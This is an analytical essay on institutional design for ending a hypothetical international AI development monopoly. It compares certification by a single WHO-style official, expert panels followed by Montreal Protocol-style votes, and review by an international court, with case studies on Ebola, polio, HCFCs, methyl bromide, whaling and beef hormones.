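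Dissent would be riskier for staff in a monopoly than it is at today's companies. A researcher who quarrels with one laboratory can now join another, and Amodei writes that rivals often copied Anthropic's safety practices after recruits cited them as their reason for joining Anthropic. A consortium's researchers would have no other frontier laboratory to join. The founders could give them secure contracts and let them move to a national safety institute at the same salary. These protections should cover both staff who think the monopoly has lasted too long and those who fear it will end too early, since the leadership may want to silence either group.

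## One official advised by experts, as at the World Health Organization

The consortium's director would be a biased judge of its rivals. The founders could instead assign certification to an official with no part in running the consortium, and require that official to consult independent experts. If the experts disagreed, the official would still have to decide.

At the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, the Director-General takes advice from experts but alone decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern" and when the emergency is over.

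### The case for a single decision-maker

A single official avoids the tied votes that can keep a committee from reaching an answer. A twelve-member panel that splits six to six has no majority for ending exclusivity or for keeping it, and its members may ask for another year of evidence rather than admit that they are stuck. An official can also side with two specialists against ten colleagues from other fields if the specialists' reasons are more convincing.

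A single official also has to defend a bad certificate alone, whereas members of a panel can blame each other. This accountability helps only if somebody can question the official and, in a serious case, dismiss them.

However, accountability may make the official too cautious. After an accident, everyone would know who had signed the certificate. The harm from ending the monopoly too late is much harder to see, so an official who refused to certify year after year would rarely be blamed for it.

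The decision would also depend on one person's attitude to risk. An official who is more afraid of opening development too early will demand more confidence before certifying. Replacing the official could therefore change the decision without any new evidence, unless the founders had written the required level of confidence into the agreement.

### How WHO declares an emergency

The Director-General's power comes from the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text, whose latest changes took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. The Regulations define an emergency as an "extraordinary event" that endangers public health in other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The definition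 contains no numbers, so two careful people could disagree about whether an outbreak meets it.

The procedure has four main steps:

1. A state that finds an event which may qualify must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing it.
2. If the Director-General thinks the event does qualify, he or she consults the state where it is happening.
3. If they agree, the Director-General asks an emergency committee of experts which measures to recommend. If they do not agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency.
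4. The Director-General makes the final decision.

The Director-General must consider five things: information from the affected state, a standard questionnaire annexed to the regulations, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks of harm to health, international spread and disruption to international traffic. The regulations give none of these more weight than the others. The Director-General could therefore go against the advice of most of the committee, either by declaring an emergency or by refusing to declare one.

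The affected state has no veto, but it can present its views to the committee. It cannot ask for a postponement to do so. The committee should include at least one expert the state has nominated.

#### Who chooses the experts

The Director-General appoints a roster of experts, and each state can have one person added to it. He or she then selects the committee from this roster and WHO's other expert panels, and considers the expertise needed and geographical balance. The committee elects its own chair, but the Director-General sets the agenda, supplies the information and can propose recommendations to the committee.

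An official with these powers could secure agreement by choosing experts who already share the official's view. WHO has a good reason to accept this risk, because Ebola and influenza outbreaks call for different specialists. A consortium would face much the same question at every review, so its founders could appoint a standing committee for fixed terms and give the certifying official no say in its membership.

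#### The pandemic emergency

The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the pandemic emergency. Whenever the Director-General declares an ordinary emergency, he or she must now also decide whether it meets the stricter definition. The cause must be a communicable disease, and four conditions must hold:

- the disease has spread widely in several states, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so;
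- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so;
- it requires rapid, fair and better coordinated international action that involves whole governments and societies.

Even at the higher level, the Director-General can only advise states, not give them orders. Levels in an AI agreement could give the official more power. The official might first allow outside laboratories to train systems up to a certain size under inspection, and end the monopoly only after experts had studied the results.

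### How an emergency ends

Temporary recommendations, such as advice to screen travellers, expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them for up to three more. Extensions cannot continue past the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. The Assembly is the annual meeting of WHO's member states.

The emergency itself has no expiry date. It ends when the Director-General, after consulting the affected states and the committee, finds that it no longer meets the definition. An affected state may propose ending the emergency and argue for this before the committee. The regulations set no deadline for the Director-General's answer.

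An AI agreement that copied these rules would produce regular reviews without guaranteeing that the monopoly would end. The official could let individual restrictions lapse and still decline at every review to certify that the danger had passed. A more useful provision lets the Director-General issue new recommendations after an emergency ends, to prevent its return or detect it quickly. The consortium's official could similarly keep inspectors in outside laboratories after exclusivity ended.

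### Decisions in 2026

On 17 May 2026, the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. It was caused by the Bundibugyo virus, which had no approved vaccine or treatment. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reported eight confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in the Congolese province of Ituri. Two more people had tested positive in Kampala, the Ugandan capital, after travelling from the Congo. Eight of the first 13 samples were positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than reported.

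According to WHO (2026), Tedros was the first Director-General to act before the experts had met. WHO had consulted both governments, and it relied on the rule that the committee advises only on measures when the Director-General and the state agree that there is an emergency. But the regulations also require the Director-General to consider the committee's advice. WHO says Tedros considered the evidence, the risks and the information from the two states, but it mentions no committee advice. The founders of an AI consortium should state whether their official may act before consulting the experts.

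The committee met on 19 May and agreed with Tedros that this was an emergency but not a pandemic emergency. Its agreement is weaker support than it appears, because by then disagreement would have forced him to reverse himself publicly in the middle of an outbreak. The later course of the epidemic is better evidence that he was right. By 24 November the Congo had reported more than 12,000 cases, and more than 5,900 people had died, according to Tribune Online's *Ebola* (2026).

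Because WHO acted quickly, its first statement wrongly listed a case in Kinshasa, the Congolese capital, as confirmed. WHO withdrew the case the same day, after a further test came back negative. The grounds for declaring an emergency did not depend on that patient. A certificate that relied on a single mistaken test of an AI system would be harder to correct, because outside laboratories might already have begun training.

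The committee met again on 18 August and 17 November, exactly 13 weeks apart. The three-month limit seems to have worked as intended, because the experts had to look at new evidence while the emergency continued. In August they expressed "grave concern" about the epidemic's growth in the Congo, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). In November Tedros accepted their advice and kept the emergency in force.

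#### Uganda ends its outbreak early

Uganda declared its own outbreak over before the usual 42-day waiting period ended. allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026) reports that WHO defended the decision, saying Uganda had stayed focused on stopping transmission and protecting public health. The report is dated 5 August, 20 days after Uganda's last detected case. The declaration covered only the national outbreak, because Uganda had no power to end the international emergency.

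By the committee's August meeting, Uganda had found no new cases, and the committee praised its rapid control of the disease. But an early declaration can turn out well by luck. If the virus had returned, Uganda could have resumed its emergency measures. A consortium might likewise require two years without a serious incident at a licensed outside laboratory before ending exclusivity, and a government whose companies were eager to start would ask the official to accept one year. The founders could let the official lengthen the period but not shorten it.

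#### Polio and the meaning of a quiet year

WHO also maintains an emergency over polio. In August 2026 its committee unanimously advised keeping the emergency in place, and the Director-General extended the recommendations for three months from 21 August, according to Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026). Pakistan and Afghanistan had recorded only four cases of wild polio that year, but 57 environmental samples from Pakistan had tested positive, and vaccinators still could not reach about 250,000 children in one part of the country. The committee warned that falling numbers did not prove the vaccination programme was good enough to eradicate the virus.

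A few years without a serious incident under an AI monopoly would be ambiguous in the same way, since they might mean that the danger had passed or only that the ban was working. But eradication is a stricter test than the definition of an emergency, which requires only that the virus stop being an extraordinary threat to other states. The committee did find that polio was still spreading internationally, so its advice fits the definition too. An AI official who stopped asking whether outsiders could develop frontier AI without unacceptable danger, and instead required that no serious incident be possible, could keep the monopoly forever while appearing merely careful.

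Experts advising Africa CDC, the African Union's health agency, suggested a way to limit this drift. Four months after the agency declared the Ebola outbreak a continental emergency under its own system, separate from WHO's, they recommended keeping that status and measuring progress against "clearly defined criteria for eventual de-escalation", according to allAfrica's *Ebola Response Shows Progress, but Outbreak Remains a Continental Emergency*. They also assessed the strength of the evidence for each conclusion. WHO's Director-General had not convened this group. An AI agreement could also require a second opinion from experts outside the official's own committee.

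### Transparency and pressure

Most meetings of WHO's committees have returned to events they had already considered. Tribune Online counts 12 committees and nine declared emergencies since 2007. Hemmat, Amri and Eisenkraft Klein (2025) analysed 101 committee statements in *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic*. They conclude that the process needs to change, and call for a standard interpretation of the criteria for an emergency and a renewed commitment by the committees to clear and transparent communication.

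The current regulations meet part of the second demand. The Director-General must tell all states the committee's membership and views, and then make this information public. WHO published its report of the August Ebola meeting ten days after the experts met.

Readers may still not learn how divided a committee was, because the regulations require only a "brief summary report" of each emergency meeting. Members of the Review Committee, a separate body that advises on how the regulations work and on changes to them, have an explicit right to attach a dissent. The articles on the emergency committee contain no such right, although its advice can be far more urgent. For an AI certificate, the founders could require each expert to submit a signed opinion before the official decides. Some technical details would have to stay secret, but the number of experts for and against could still be published.

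Governments can also put pressure on the official. WHO needs prompt and honest information from the country with the outbreak, so a Director-General has reason to stay on good terms with its government. In May, Tedros thanked the Congo and Uganda for their "frankness in assessing the risk". This may have been only courtesy, but a government that expected a declaration to damage its trade might be less frank. The AI official would likewise depend on the consortium for information. If the consortium's director wanted to delay certification, he or she could send evidence slowly or send only the worst test results. The official would therefore need a legal right to inspect the consortium's systems and question its staff without the director's permission.

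### What an AI agreement could copy

States may tolerate a powerful Director-General because the office cannot compel them to do much. They can adopt health measures stricter than WHO recommends if those measures have a scientific basis and restrict travel and trade no more than necessary. A state whose extra measures significantly disrupt traffic must explain them to WHO, which can ask it to reconsider. When Tedros declared the Ebola emergency, WHO advised every country to keep its borders open but could not force any to comply. States can also reject amendments to the regulations before a deadline, as four did with changes adopted in 2022.

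Certifying the end of an AI monopoly would have much greater effects. If the certificate itself lifted the ban, one official could expose every state to the risk, including states that had argued against certification. Stricter rules at home would not protect them from systems built abroad.

The two decisions also differ in which mistake is easier to undo. Declaring a health emergency is usually the cautious choice, and a Director-General who overreacts can end the emergency a few weeks later. In an AI agreement, the cautious choice is usually to keep the ban. The WHO model therefore supports letting an official halt training quickly, much like the power in the MIRI draft to change computing limits for thirty days. It gives less support to letting the same official end exclusivity alone.

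The founders could require both the official and a majority of the experts to approve an opening. The table shows the effect with invented figures. It assumes that the official and the committee would each approve 10 per cent of unsafe openings and refuse 10 per cent of safe ones.

| Who must approve | Unsafe openings approved | Safe openings refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| The official alone | 10% | 10% |
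| Both, if their errors are unrelated | 1% | 19% |
| Both, if the committee repeats half of the official's errors | 5% | 15% |

The last row is more realistic than the second because the official and the committee would study much of the same evidence, and it would be even more realistic if the official had picked the committee. When safe and unsafe proposals are equally common, the total number of mistakes is the same in every row, so a second approval only replaces some early openings with late ones. That suits founders who fear opening too early more than they fear a permanent monopoly.

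Under this rule, an official who refused to sign could keep the monopoly in force even if every expert wanted to end it. The founders could require the official to publish reasons for each refusal and let the member states overrule the official by vote.

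## Expert assessment followed by a vote, as under the Montreal Protocol

If member states can overrule an official who refuses to certify, they could also decide for themselves after hearing from experts. A panel would report what frontier AI systems can do and whether safety methods work outside the consortium. States would then vote on whether to accept the remaining risk, and no single state could veto the result.

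The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, divides the work in this way.

### Adjustments and amendments

Three panels advise the treaty's parties. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the ozone layer, the Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies the harm from ultraviolet radiation, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel studies substitutes for the controlled chemicals. The panels publish full assessments every four years. The parties must base changes to the controls on these assessments, but they do not have to wait for a panel to recommend one.

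An adjustment changes the size or timing of cuts in chemicals the treaty already controls. It binds every party without ratification, including those that opposed it. An amendment, which can add new chemicals or other duties, binds only the states that ratify it.

By September 2007 the Montreal Protocol had 191 parties, but only 132 had ratified the amendment agreed in Beijing in 1999, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007), a report on that year's meeting. Eight years after the negotiations, the other 59 were still not bound by the new rules.

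The United States, which objected to binding amendments for seabed mining in 1982, accepted binding adjustments for ozone. One likely reason is that an adjustment can only change the controls on chemicals a state has already agreed to limit. States can also leave the Protocol, but only after four years, and Finke notes that none has done so.

If the founders of an AI consortium wanted a vote to end exclusivity to work like an adjustment, they would have to put that power in the original treaty. Otherwise ending exclusivity would probably require an amendment, and a few parliaments that were slow to ratify it could keep the ban in force in their own countries for years after the vote.

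### Two majorities in one vote

The current procedure, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, has four steps:

1. The secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
2. The parties make every effort to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt the adjustment. Those in favour must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed countries voting.
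4. The United Nations Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty, notifies the parties, and the adjustment normally takes effect six months later.

The 1987 version of the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* also required consensus if possible and otherwise a two-thirds majority, but the states in that majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. That rule favoured large consumers, much as weighted voting would favour large contributors to an AI consortium. The later rule counts countries instead of consumption and prevents either group from outvoting the other.

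Suppose, for example, that a consortium has 30 member states and all of them vote. Ten have a frontier AI industry, and one of those ten owns 52 per cent of the computing power.

| Rule for ending exclusivity | Who can block it |
|---|---|
| Two thirds of the members | Any 11 states |
| Two thirds, with at least half of the computing power | The largest state alone, or any 11 states |
| Two thirds, with a majority of both groups | Any 5 of the AI states, any 10 of the others, or any 11 states |

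Under a simple two-thirds rule, the 20 states without an AI industry could vote to end the monopoly even if all ten states with one objected. A double majority prevents this without giving the largest state a veto.

The rule fails if one group is very small. If only the United States and China counted as AI states, a majority of that group would require both, so each would have a veto. The group needs at least three members to prevent a single state from blocking a decision.

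Somebody must also decide which group each country belongs to. South Africa joined the Montreal Protocol as a developed country, but the parties moved it to the developing group in 1997, which later helped it qualify for financial aid. In an AI consortium, a state might seek to join the smaller group because each vote there counts for more.

The 1987 text also made it harder to cancel one scheduled cut than to adopt a new one. From July 1998, developed countries would have to halve their consumption of the main controlled chemicals from 1986 levels. Cancelling this cut required a two-thirds majority of the parties, representing at least two thirds of total consumption. Adopting a new cut also required a two-thirds majority, but it had to represent only half of consumption. An AI agreement could similarly require more support for ending the ban than for tightening it.

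### How an adjustment became binding

In 2007 the parties sped up the phase-out of hydrochlorofluorocarbons, or HCFCs, which industry had adopted as temporary substitutes for more damaging chemicals. The process began at the meeting in New Delhi that ended on 3 November 2006, where governments asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to examine ways of reducing HCFCs, including their timing and feasibility, and to report before the next annual meeting.

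Countries submitted six proposals for a faster schedule to that meeting, which opened in Montreal on 17 September 2007. Some, such as Mauritius and the United States, submitted their own, and others, such as Argentina and Brazil, submitted one jointly. The panel recommended moving faster, but its task force had not assessed the cost-effectiveness of the alternatives. Kuwait called an accelerated schedule unrealistic, citing urban growth in Asia and a lack of substitutes.

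The experts could not settle who should pay or how soon developing countries should start. A smaller group of governments negotiated in private from Tuesday to Friday. Developing countries accepted larger cuts in exchange for a promise of stable funding and a later baseline for measuring the cuts. The parties adopted the adjustment on 21 September.

Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6*, developed countries would end production and consumption by 2020 and developing countries by 2030, ten years earlier than before in each case, with small allowances for servicing equipment. IISD (2008), a Canadian research institute, reported that the adjustment became binding on every party on 14 May 2008. That was nearly eight months after the meeting, about as long as the treaty's first adjustments took in 1990 and 1991.

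#### The vote nobody seems to have used

The parties may never have needed the double-majority vote. President George W. Bush said that developed and developing nations had "reached consensus" on the 2007 schedule, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Recent International Developments in Saving the Ozone Layer*. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's short history of the meetings from 1990 to 2005 mentions several adjustments but no vote on any of them.

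An unused vote can still affect negotiations, because a state that knows the others can outvote it has less to gain from holding out. But the 2007 compromise might have succeeded without that threat, since developing countries received money and more time. The record therefore gives little evidence of what would happen if a majority overruled a powerful state, which might be necessary to end an AI monopoly.

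### Methyl bromide and requests for more

Most adjustments to the Montreal Protocol made its controls stricter. The exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide used to fumigate soil, stored food and mills, are a better test for AI because governments asked for permission to continue a banned activity.

Developed countries had agreed to stop producing and consuming methyl bromide by 1 January 2005, except for critical uses that had no technically and economically feasible alternative. A government that wanted an exemption had to justify it. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, which works under the technology panel, recommended an amount, and the parties then decided.

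In November 2003 the parties could not agree on exemptions under this procedure, so they called the treaty's first extraordinary meeting for the following March. The European Union supported the deadline at that meeting, while 13 industrialised countries wanted exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004), which advises the US Congress. The United States asked for an exemption equal to 39 per cent of its 1991 level for 2005. The compromise covered only 2005 and capped new production at 30 per cent of 1991 levels. Countries with larger exemptions had to draw the rest from existing stocks.

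#### Requested, recommended and approved

The table shows, in tonnes, how far governments followed the committee on the requests for 2008. The UNEP Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluations of 2006 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Matters* (2006) lists the amounts requested and recommended, and the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/13* lists the uses that governments approved in New Delhi.

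| Country | Requested | Recommended | Approved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 6,415 | 4,339 | 5,356 |
| Japan | 590 | 444 | 444 |
| Australia | 51 | 39 | 47 |
| Canada | 42 | 42 | 36 |

Governments restored about half of what the committee had cut from the United States' allowance. They limited new American production to 4,595 tonnes and required the other 761 tonnes to come from stocks, so new production exceeded the committee's figure by only 6 per cent. Whether governments largely followed or overruled the experts therefore depends on whether one compares the committee's figure with the total allowance or with new production.

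Australia's extra amount was for rice, a request the committee had said it could not assess without more information. Governments approved most of it anyway and made the remaining 1.8 tonnes conditional on the panel's next report.

The main scientific dispute was over how quickly American growers could change their methods. For tomatoes, peppers, aubergines and strawberries in the south-east, the committee assumed that a quarter of the remaining use could move to alternatives in 2008, citing experience in Spain, Italy and Australia. Four of the 31 members present disagreed. They thought that, unless the committee had strong evidence about conditions in the United States, it should accept the American government's timetable. They also argued that other countries had moved faster partly because regulators there had restricted supply.

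All four dissenters came from one country, and they asked the panel to withhold their names. The panel's leaders agreed "with reservation" and asked governments whether to allow anonymous dissent in future. Anonymity may protect an expert from an employer, but it prevents readers from checking whether the dissenters had helped to prepare the request they were defending.

In New Delhi the United States similarly complained that the committee had substituted its own judgement for that of governments. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol MOP 18* (2006) reports that a few developed countries considered the committee merely advisory, while others said governments were in no position to question it. The European Community accepted significant cuts to its members' requests. Switzerland treated accepting the recommended amounts as a matter of principle.

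The phase-out continued under this procedure. Approved American use fell 44 per cent, from 9,553 tonnes in 2005 to 5,356 in 2008. In 2007, the European Union said that the new exemptions followed the committee's recommendations. Annual approval probably helped, because governments had to justify their remaining needs every year. The United States had proposed multi-year exemptions, but the parties postponed a decision.

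#### A limit on what states can approve

An AI consortium could copy the Protocol's annual exemptions by licensing outside laboratories one at a time, for a year each. But if states could approve more than the experts recommended, the country with the largest AI industry might gain the most, as the country that requested the most methyl bromide did.

The founders could prevent this by requiring both the panel's support and the states' approval for any opening. In 2008 that rule would have held American use to 4,339 tonnes. But it would also let a cautious panel prolong the monopoly against the wishes of every government.

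Provisional approval warrants particular caution. For one round of exemptions, governments gave interim approval to 36 requests totalling 3,045 tonnes. After a fuller review, the committee recommended only 1,084 tonnes for final approval, according to a UNEP Ozone Secretariat document. For 17 of the requests, nobody had sent any further information. A laboratory with interim approval might finish its training run before a fuller review could stop it.

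### Experts with ties to industry

People who know whether a pesticide has a workable substitute often work for companies or governments that use or regulate it. The methyl bromide committee does not exclude them. In the 2006 round, members had to tell the committee's chairs about any national, regional or business involvement in preparing a request. Some members with a possible conflict withdrew from assessing the request, while others gave technical advice only when colleagues asked.

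The disclosure forms were internal documents, so outsiders had to trust the chairs to act on them. In New Delhi, Greenpeace argued that the technical committees should include only experts with no financial ties to the chemical industry. That would remove an obvious source of bias, but it could also exclude people who knew which alternatives worked on real farms.

Some experts also depended on governments for money. In 2006 the technology panel asked for help with travel costs for some experts from developed countries, and the United States and Australia suggested that those countries support their own experts. A year later Switzerland proposed funding the methyl bromide committee's administration and travel, but withdrew the plan after the United States opposed it. Governments that wanted exemptions could therefore pay for some of the experts who judged their requests. An AI consortium could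 avoid this by funding its panel from contributions that members could not withhold.

### Finke's two stages for AI

Finke makes the closest existing proposal for AI. It is for an agreement by NATO members and China to limit the computing power used in training, not for a monopoly, but it too separates expert work from state consent.

The limit would apply for five years. During that time, the signatories would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit and later judge whether developers had met them. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society, and would take effect only if the signatories agreed to them. If the signatories had not agreed after five years, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. Any state could leave at four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

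The model for this is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states promised to study ozone depletion before they accepted any binding cuts. The Montreal Protocol followed two years later. Finke argues that AI develops too fast for states to leave it unrestricted while they do the research, so they should set the limit first and decide later only the conditions for relaxing it. Five years under the limit would also show how it affected safety research.

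Finke wants states to approve the conditions because some states will fear AI more than others, and an organisation acting alone might choose conditions that states found too lax or too strict. Their approval would also fix the conditions before anyone knew whether developers had met them.

The notice period is based on the time it takes to build a data centre. Finke imagines that a country outside the agreement obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months, so signatories could leave before the outsider was ready to train. If no outside country could catch up, Finke would not allow withdrawal. A worldwide monopoly is supposed to create that situation, so a consortium that covered every capable state would have little reason to copy the withdrawal clause. If it did, a member that lost a vote could declare an extraordinary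 event and start training within months.

#### Agreement twice over

The proposal is weakest when the signatories disagree. They must first agree on the conditions, and if they can't, they need a further agreement to extend the limit. The states that blocked the conditions could block the extension too.

Suppose eight of nine signatories support strict conditions and one, whose companies are ready to train larger models, wants weaker ones. If adopting the conditions and extending the limit both require unanimity, the ninth state can block the conditions and then the extension. Finke writes that the agreement "should end after 5 years", so the limit would presumably lapse. One state could then end the restriction for everyone by refusing to agree. Finke does not explain what would happen if the signatories extended the limit and still had not agreed on conditions after seven years.

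Companies could also prepare for this outcome. When discussing fixed time limits, Finke warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse may use the remaining time to prepare for much larger projects, and that lobbyists may focus on the renewal decision. A government whose companies had already invested in these preparations would have even less reason to renew.

Finke suggests letting a chosen subset of signatories approve the conditions if full agreement looks unlikely. If the subset were the United States and China, each would still have a veto. A Montreal-style double majority would be safer because it does not require any particular state's approval. But in the 30-member consortium, five AI states could still block the conditions and then the extension. The voting rule makes deadlock less likely but cannot determine what should happen if one occurs.

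### How far ozone resembles AI

The 2007 adjustment moved up the deadlines for states to give up chemicals. If the experts had been wrong, industry would have spent money too early, but governments could have relaxed the schedule later. A vote to end an AI monopoly would loosen controls instead, and if the experts were wrong, governments might not be able to restore them.

Governments can measure chemicals in tonnes and weight each one by how much ozone it destroys, but the dispute over methyl bromide still depended on a forecast of how quickly farmers would change their methods. A panel on AI would have to make similar forecasts without an agreed unit for measuring the danger, so states could more easily claim that their own circumstances were different.

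The ozone procedure is also slow. The HCFC adjustment took about 14 months from proposal to binding effect, including the six months' notice before the meeting and the wait after it. At the yearly rate cited in the MIRI paper, the computation needed for a given AI capability would fall by a factor of about 3.6 in that time. This delay is a serious objection to using the procedure to tighten a computing limit, but a weak objection to using it to end a monopoly, which is less urgent.

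Ozone experts could also check governments' figures against measurements of the air. In 2006 the parties noted that atmospheric measurements of carbon tetrachloride, another controlled chemical, implied far higher industrial emissions than the reported data did. Nobody outside an AI consortium could take a comparable measurement of its systems, so the panel's own access to them matters even more.

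## An international court

If a scientific panel only advises and governments vote, a majority that profits from the AI monopoly could keep it going even after the panel finds that every agreed condition for ending it has been met. The founders could let the outvoted states challenge such a decision before an international court.

### The case for judges

Judges would own no equity in the consortium and would not be competing to build frontier AI. They also have to give reasons for their rulings. At the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, judges who disagree with a ruling can publish their own opinions. Readers therefore learn much more about disagreements among the judges than they do about disagreements in WHO's emergency committees, whose meetings WHO summarizes briefly.

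A court can also require states to apply criteria they accepted earlier. Suppose the nine-state agreement required exclusivity to end once inspectors could detect dangerous training runs in time and a supervised outside laboratory had worked for two years without a serious incident. The panel finds that both conditions hold, but four states vote against ending exclusivity, which blocks the two-thirds majority. The other five could ask the court whether the agreement allowed the four to refuse.

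What a court could order would depend on the agreement's wording. The members of the International Whaling Commission promised only to assess their moratorium and "consider" other catch limits, which gives a judge little ground for ordering them to adopt any. An AI agreement would have to state that exclusivity ends when certain conditions are met, and those conditions would have to be specific. If the agreement referred only to "unacceptable danger", the judges would have to choose the acceptable level of risk themselves, and legal training gives them no special authority to do that.

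### Deciding the question or reviewing someone else's answer

A court could hear the evidence and decide whether AI was safe enough for others to develop, replacing the panel and the voters as the certifying body. Or it could leave that decision to another body and review only whether that body had followed the agreed procedure, for example by consulting the panel and voting on time.

Many courts take an intermediate approach and ask whether the other body's conclusion was reasonable, even if the judges might have reached a different one. Lawyers call the strictness of this check the standard of review. Three international disputes over scientific evidence illustrate its importance.

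#### Pulp mills on a shared river

Argentina sued Uruguay on 4 May 2006, according to the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010). Argentina argued that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on the river between them in breach of a 1975 treaty. On 20 April 2010 the court found that Uruguay had failed to notify and inform Argentina as the treaty required. It did not find that Uruguay had broken its duty to prevent pollution, because Argentina had not proved a breach.

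The judges applied the ordinary burden of proof. They considered it their own responsibility to decide which facts were relevant, "to assess their probative value", and to draw conclusions, and they appointed no experts.

Three judges voted against the finding on pollution. Two of them, Al-Khasawneh and Simma (2010), argue in *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma* that a court cannot judge without expert help whether a two-dimensional or a three-dimensional model better describes a river's flow, or how phosphorus might lead to an algal bloom. They object that the court's method could not support a conclusion either way about whether Uruguay had polluted the river.

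The two governments had presented scientists as members of their legal teams, so nobody could cross-examine them as expert witnesses. International Law Observer's *ICJ delivers judgment in Pulp Mills dispute* notes that the court had expressed concern about this practice. Al-Khasawneh and Simma thought it should have gone further, either by having the parties' experts questioned or by appointing its own. It had appointed its own in the 1940s, when it sent three naval experts to judge whether Albania could have seen ships laying mines off its coast. *Declaration of Judge Yusuf* adds that a report ordered by the court would have given both governments more confidence in the court's technical evaluation.

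If the evidence in an AI case were inconclusive, the burden of proof would decide the outcome. The monopoly would continue if the states seeking to end it had to prove that ending it was safe, and it would end if the states seeking to keep it had to prove danger. The founders should therefore assign the burden in the agreement rather than leave it to the judges.

#### Japan's research whaling

The whaling treaty lets governments issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and exempts such whaling from the moratorium. Japan issued permits for an Antarctic programme called JARPA II, which Australia challenged at the International Court of Justice on 31 May 2010. In its judgment of 31 March 2014, *Whaling in the Antarctic*, the court asked whether the programme involved scientific research and whether, in its use of lethal methods, its "design and implementation are reasonable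 in relation to achieving its stated objectives".

Japan first argued that the court could check only whether a decision was arbitrary, manifestly unreasonable or made in bad faith. Near the end of the hearings, Japan accepted that a decision also had to be objectively reasonable. The court expected Japan, which had issued the permits, to explain the basis for them. It declined to settle matters of scientific or whaling policy, or to decide whether Japan had chosen the best research methods.

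This time, opposing lawyers also cross-examined the scientific experts, two called by Australia and one by Japan, and several judges questioned them. The governments still chose the experts, so this addressed only part of the criticism from the pulp mills case.

The International Court of Justice's own summary of the judgment lists the main problems with the programme:

- Japan planned to kill about 850 minke whales a year, roughly twice as many as in the last years of its previous programme, although the two programmes had similar aims.
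- It killed 853 in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13, and never revised its objectives or targets.
- By Japan's own calculations, the planned samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to provide the information it needed.
- The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether methods that did not kill whales could replace part of the catch.
- After the programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which related to the programme's objectives.

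The court found by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside the research exemption, and it ordered Japan to revoke them. None of the regular judges was Australian, so Australia had used its right to choose a judge for the case. That judge voted with the majority, and the Japanese judge dissented. Without their votes the result would have been eleven to three, so national loyalty did not decide the case. A consortium's founders could still bar judges from cases that involve their own countries.

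The judges found these problems by comparing Japan's plans with its conduct, without having to settle disputes in whale biology. They could examine an AI decision in the same way. Suppose a majority refused to end the monopoly because outside laboratories monitored only 95 per cent of their AI agents' actions, although the consortium monitored 90 per cent of its own. A court could find this reasoning inconsistent without knowing what percentage would be safe.

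The method is better at catching carelessness and pretexts than honest mistakes. A majority that kept consistent records and answered every objection would probably pass, even if it had misjudged the danger.

#### Hormones in beef

The third dispute most resembles certification, because it concerned trade retaliation that was lawful only until somebody fixed the problem behind it. The European Communities, now part of the European Union, banned meat from cattle treated with six growth hormones. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which hears appeals in trade disputes, held that the ban did not rest on a proper risk assessment. The WTO later authorised the United States and Canada to retaliate by suspending trade concessions.

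In 2003 the Europeans adopted a new directive, which they said corrected the fault. The United States and Canada disagreed and continued to retaliate. The Europeans requested consultations on 8 November 2004, according to InforMEA's *United States — Continued Suspension of Obligations in the EC — Hormones Dispute* (2008), and the Appellate Body issued its report on 16 October 2008.

The WTO report *United States* (2008) holds that a state can end retaliation only if its new measure cures the fault; announcing that it has complied is not enough. If the two sides disagree, both have a duty to seek a ruling, and either may start the case. The state that broke the rules must describe its new measure and explain how it corrects the fault. The other side must prove any further objections. If the other side refuses to take part, the judges can rule without it. Once the WTO adopts a finding of compliance,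 the right to retaliate ends automatically.

An AI agreement could copy most of this. States that wanted to end exclusivity would explain how each condition had been met, and opponents would have to prove that something was still wrong. Opponents could not prevent a ruling by staying away. The ban would lapse once the court confirmed that the conditions held, without another vote that a minority could block. The court would have much more power than if it only reviewed a vote.

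The dispute also concerned how closely judges should examine the science. A WTO news item (2008) reports the European reading of the decision, under which trade judges ask whether "coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence" support a risk assessment, without having to repeat the assessment or decide which science is best.

If respectable experts disagreed about AI, a decision to end the monopoly and a decision to wait might both be reasonable, and a court that reviewed only for reasonableness would uphold whichever one the certifying body had made. Such review therefore leaves the hardest disagreements to the body that the founders chose, and cannot make up for a poor choice of body.

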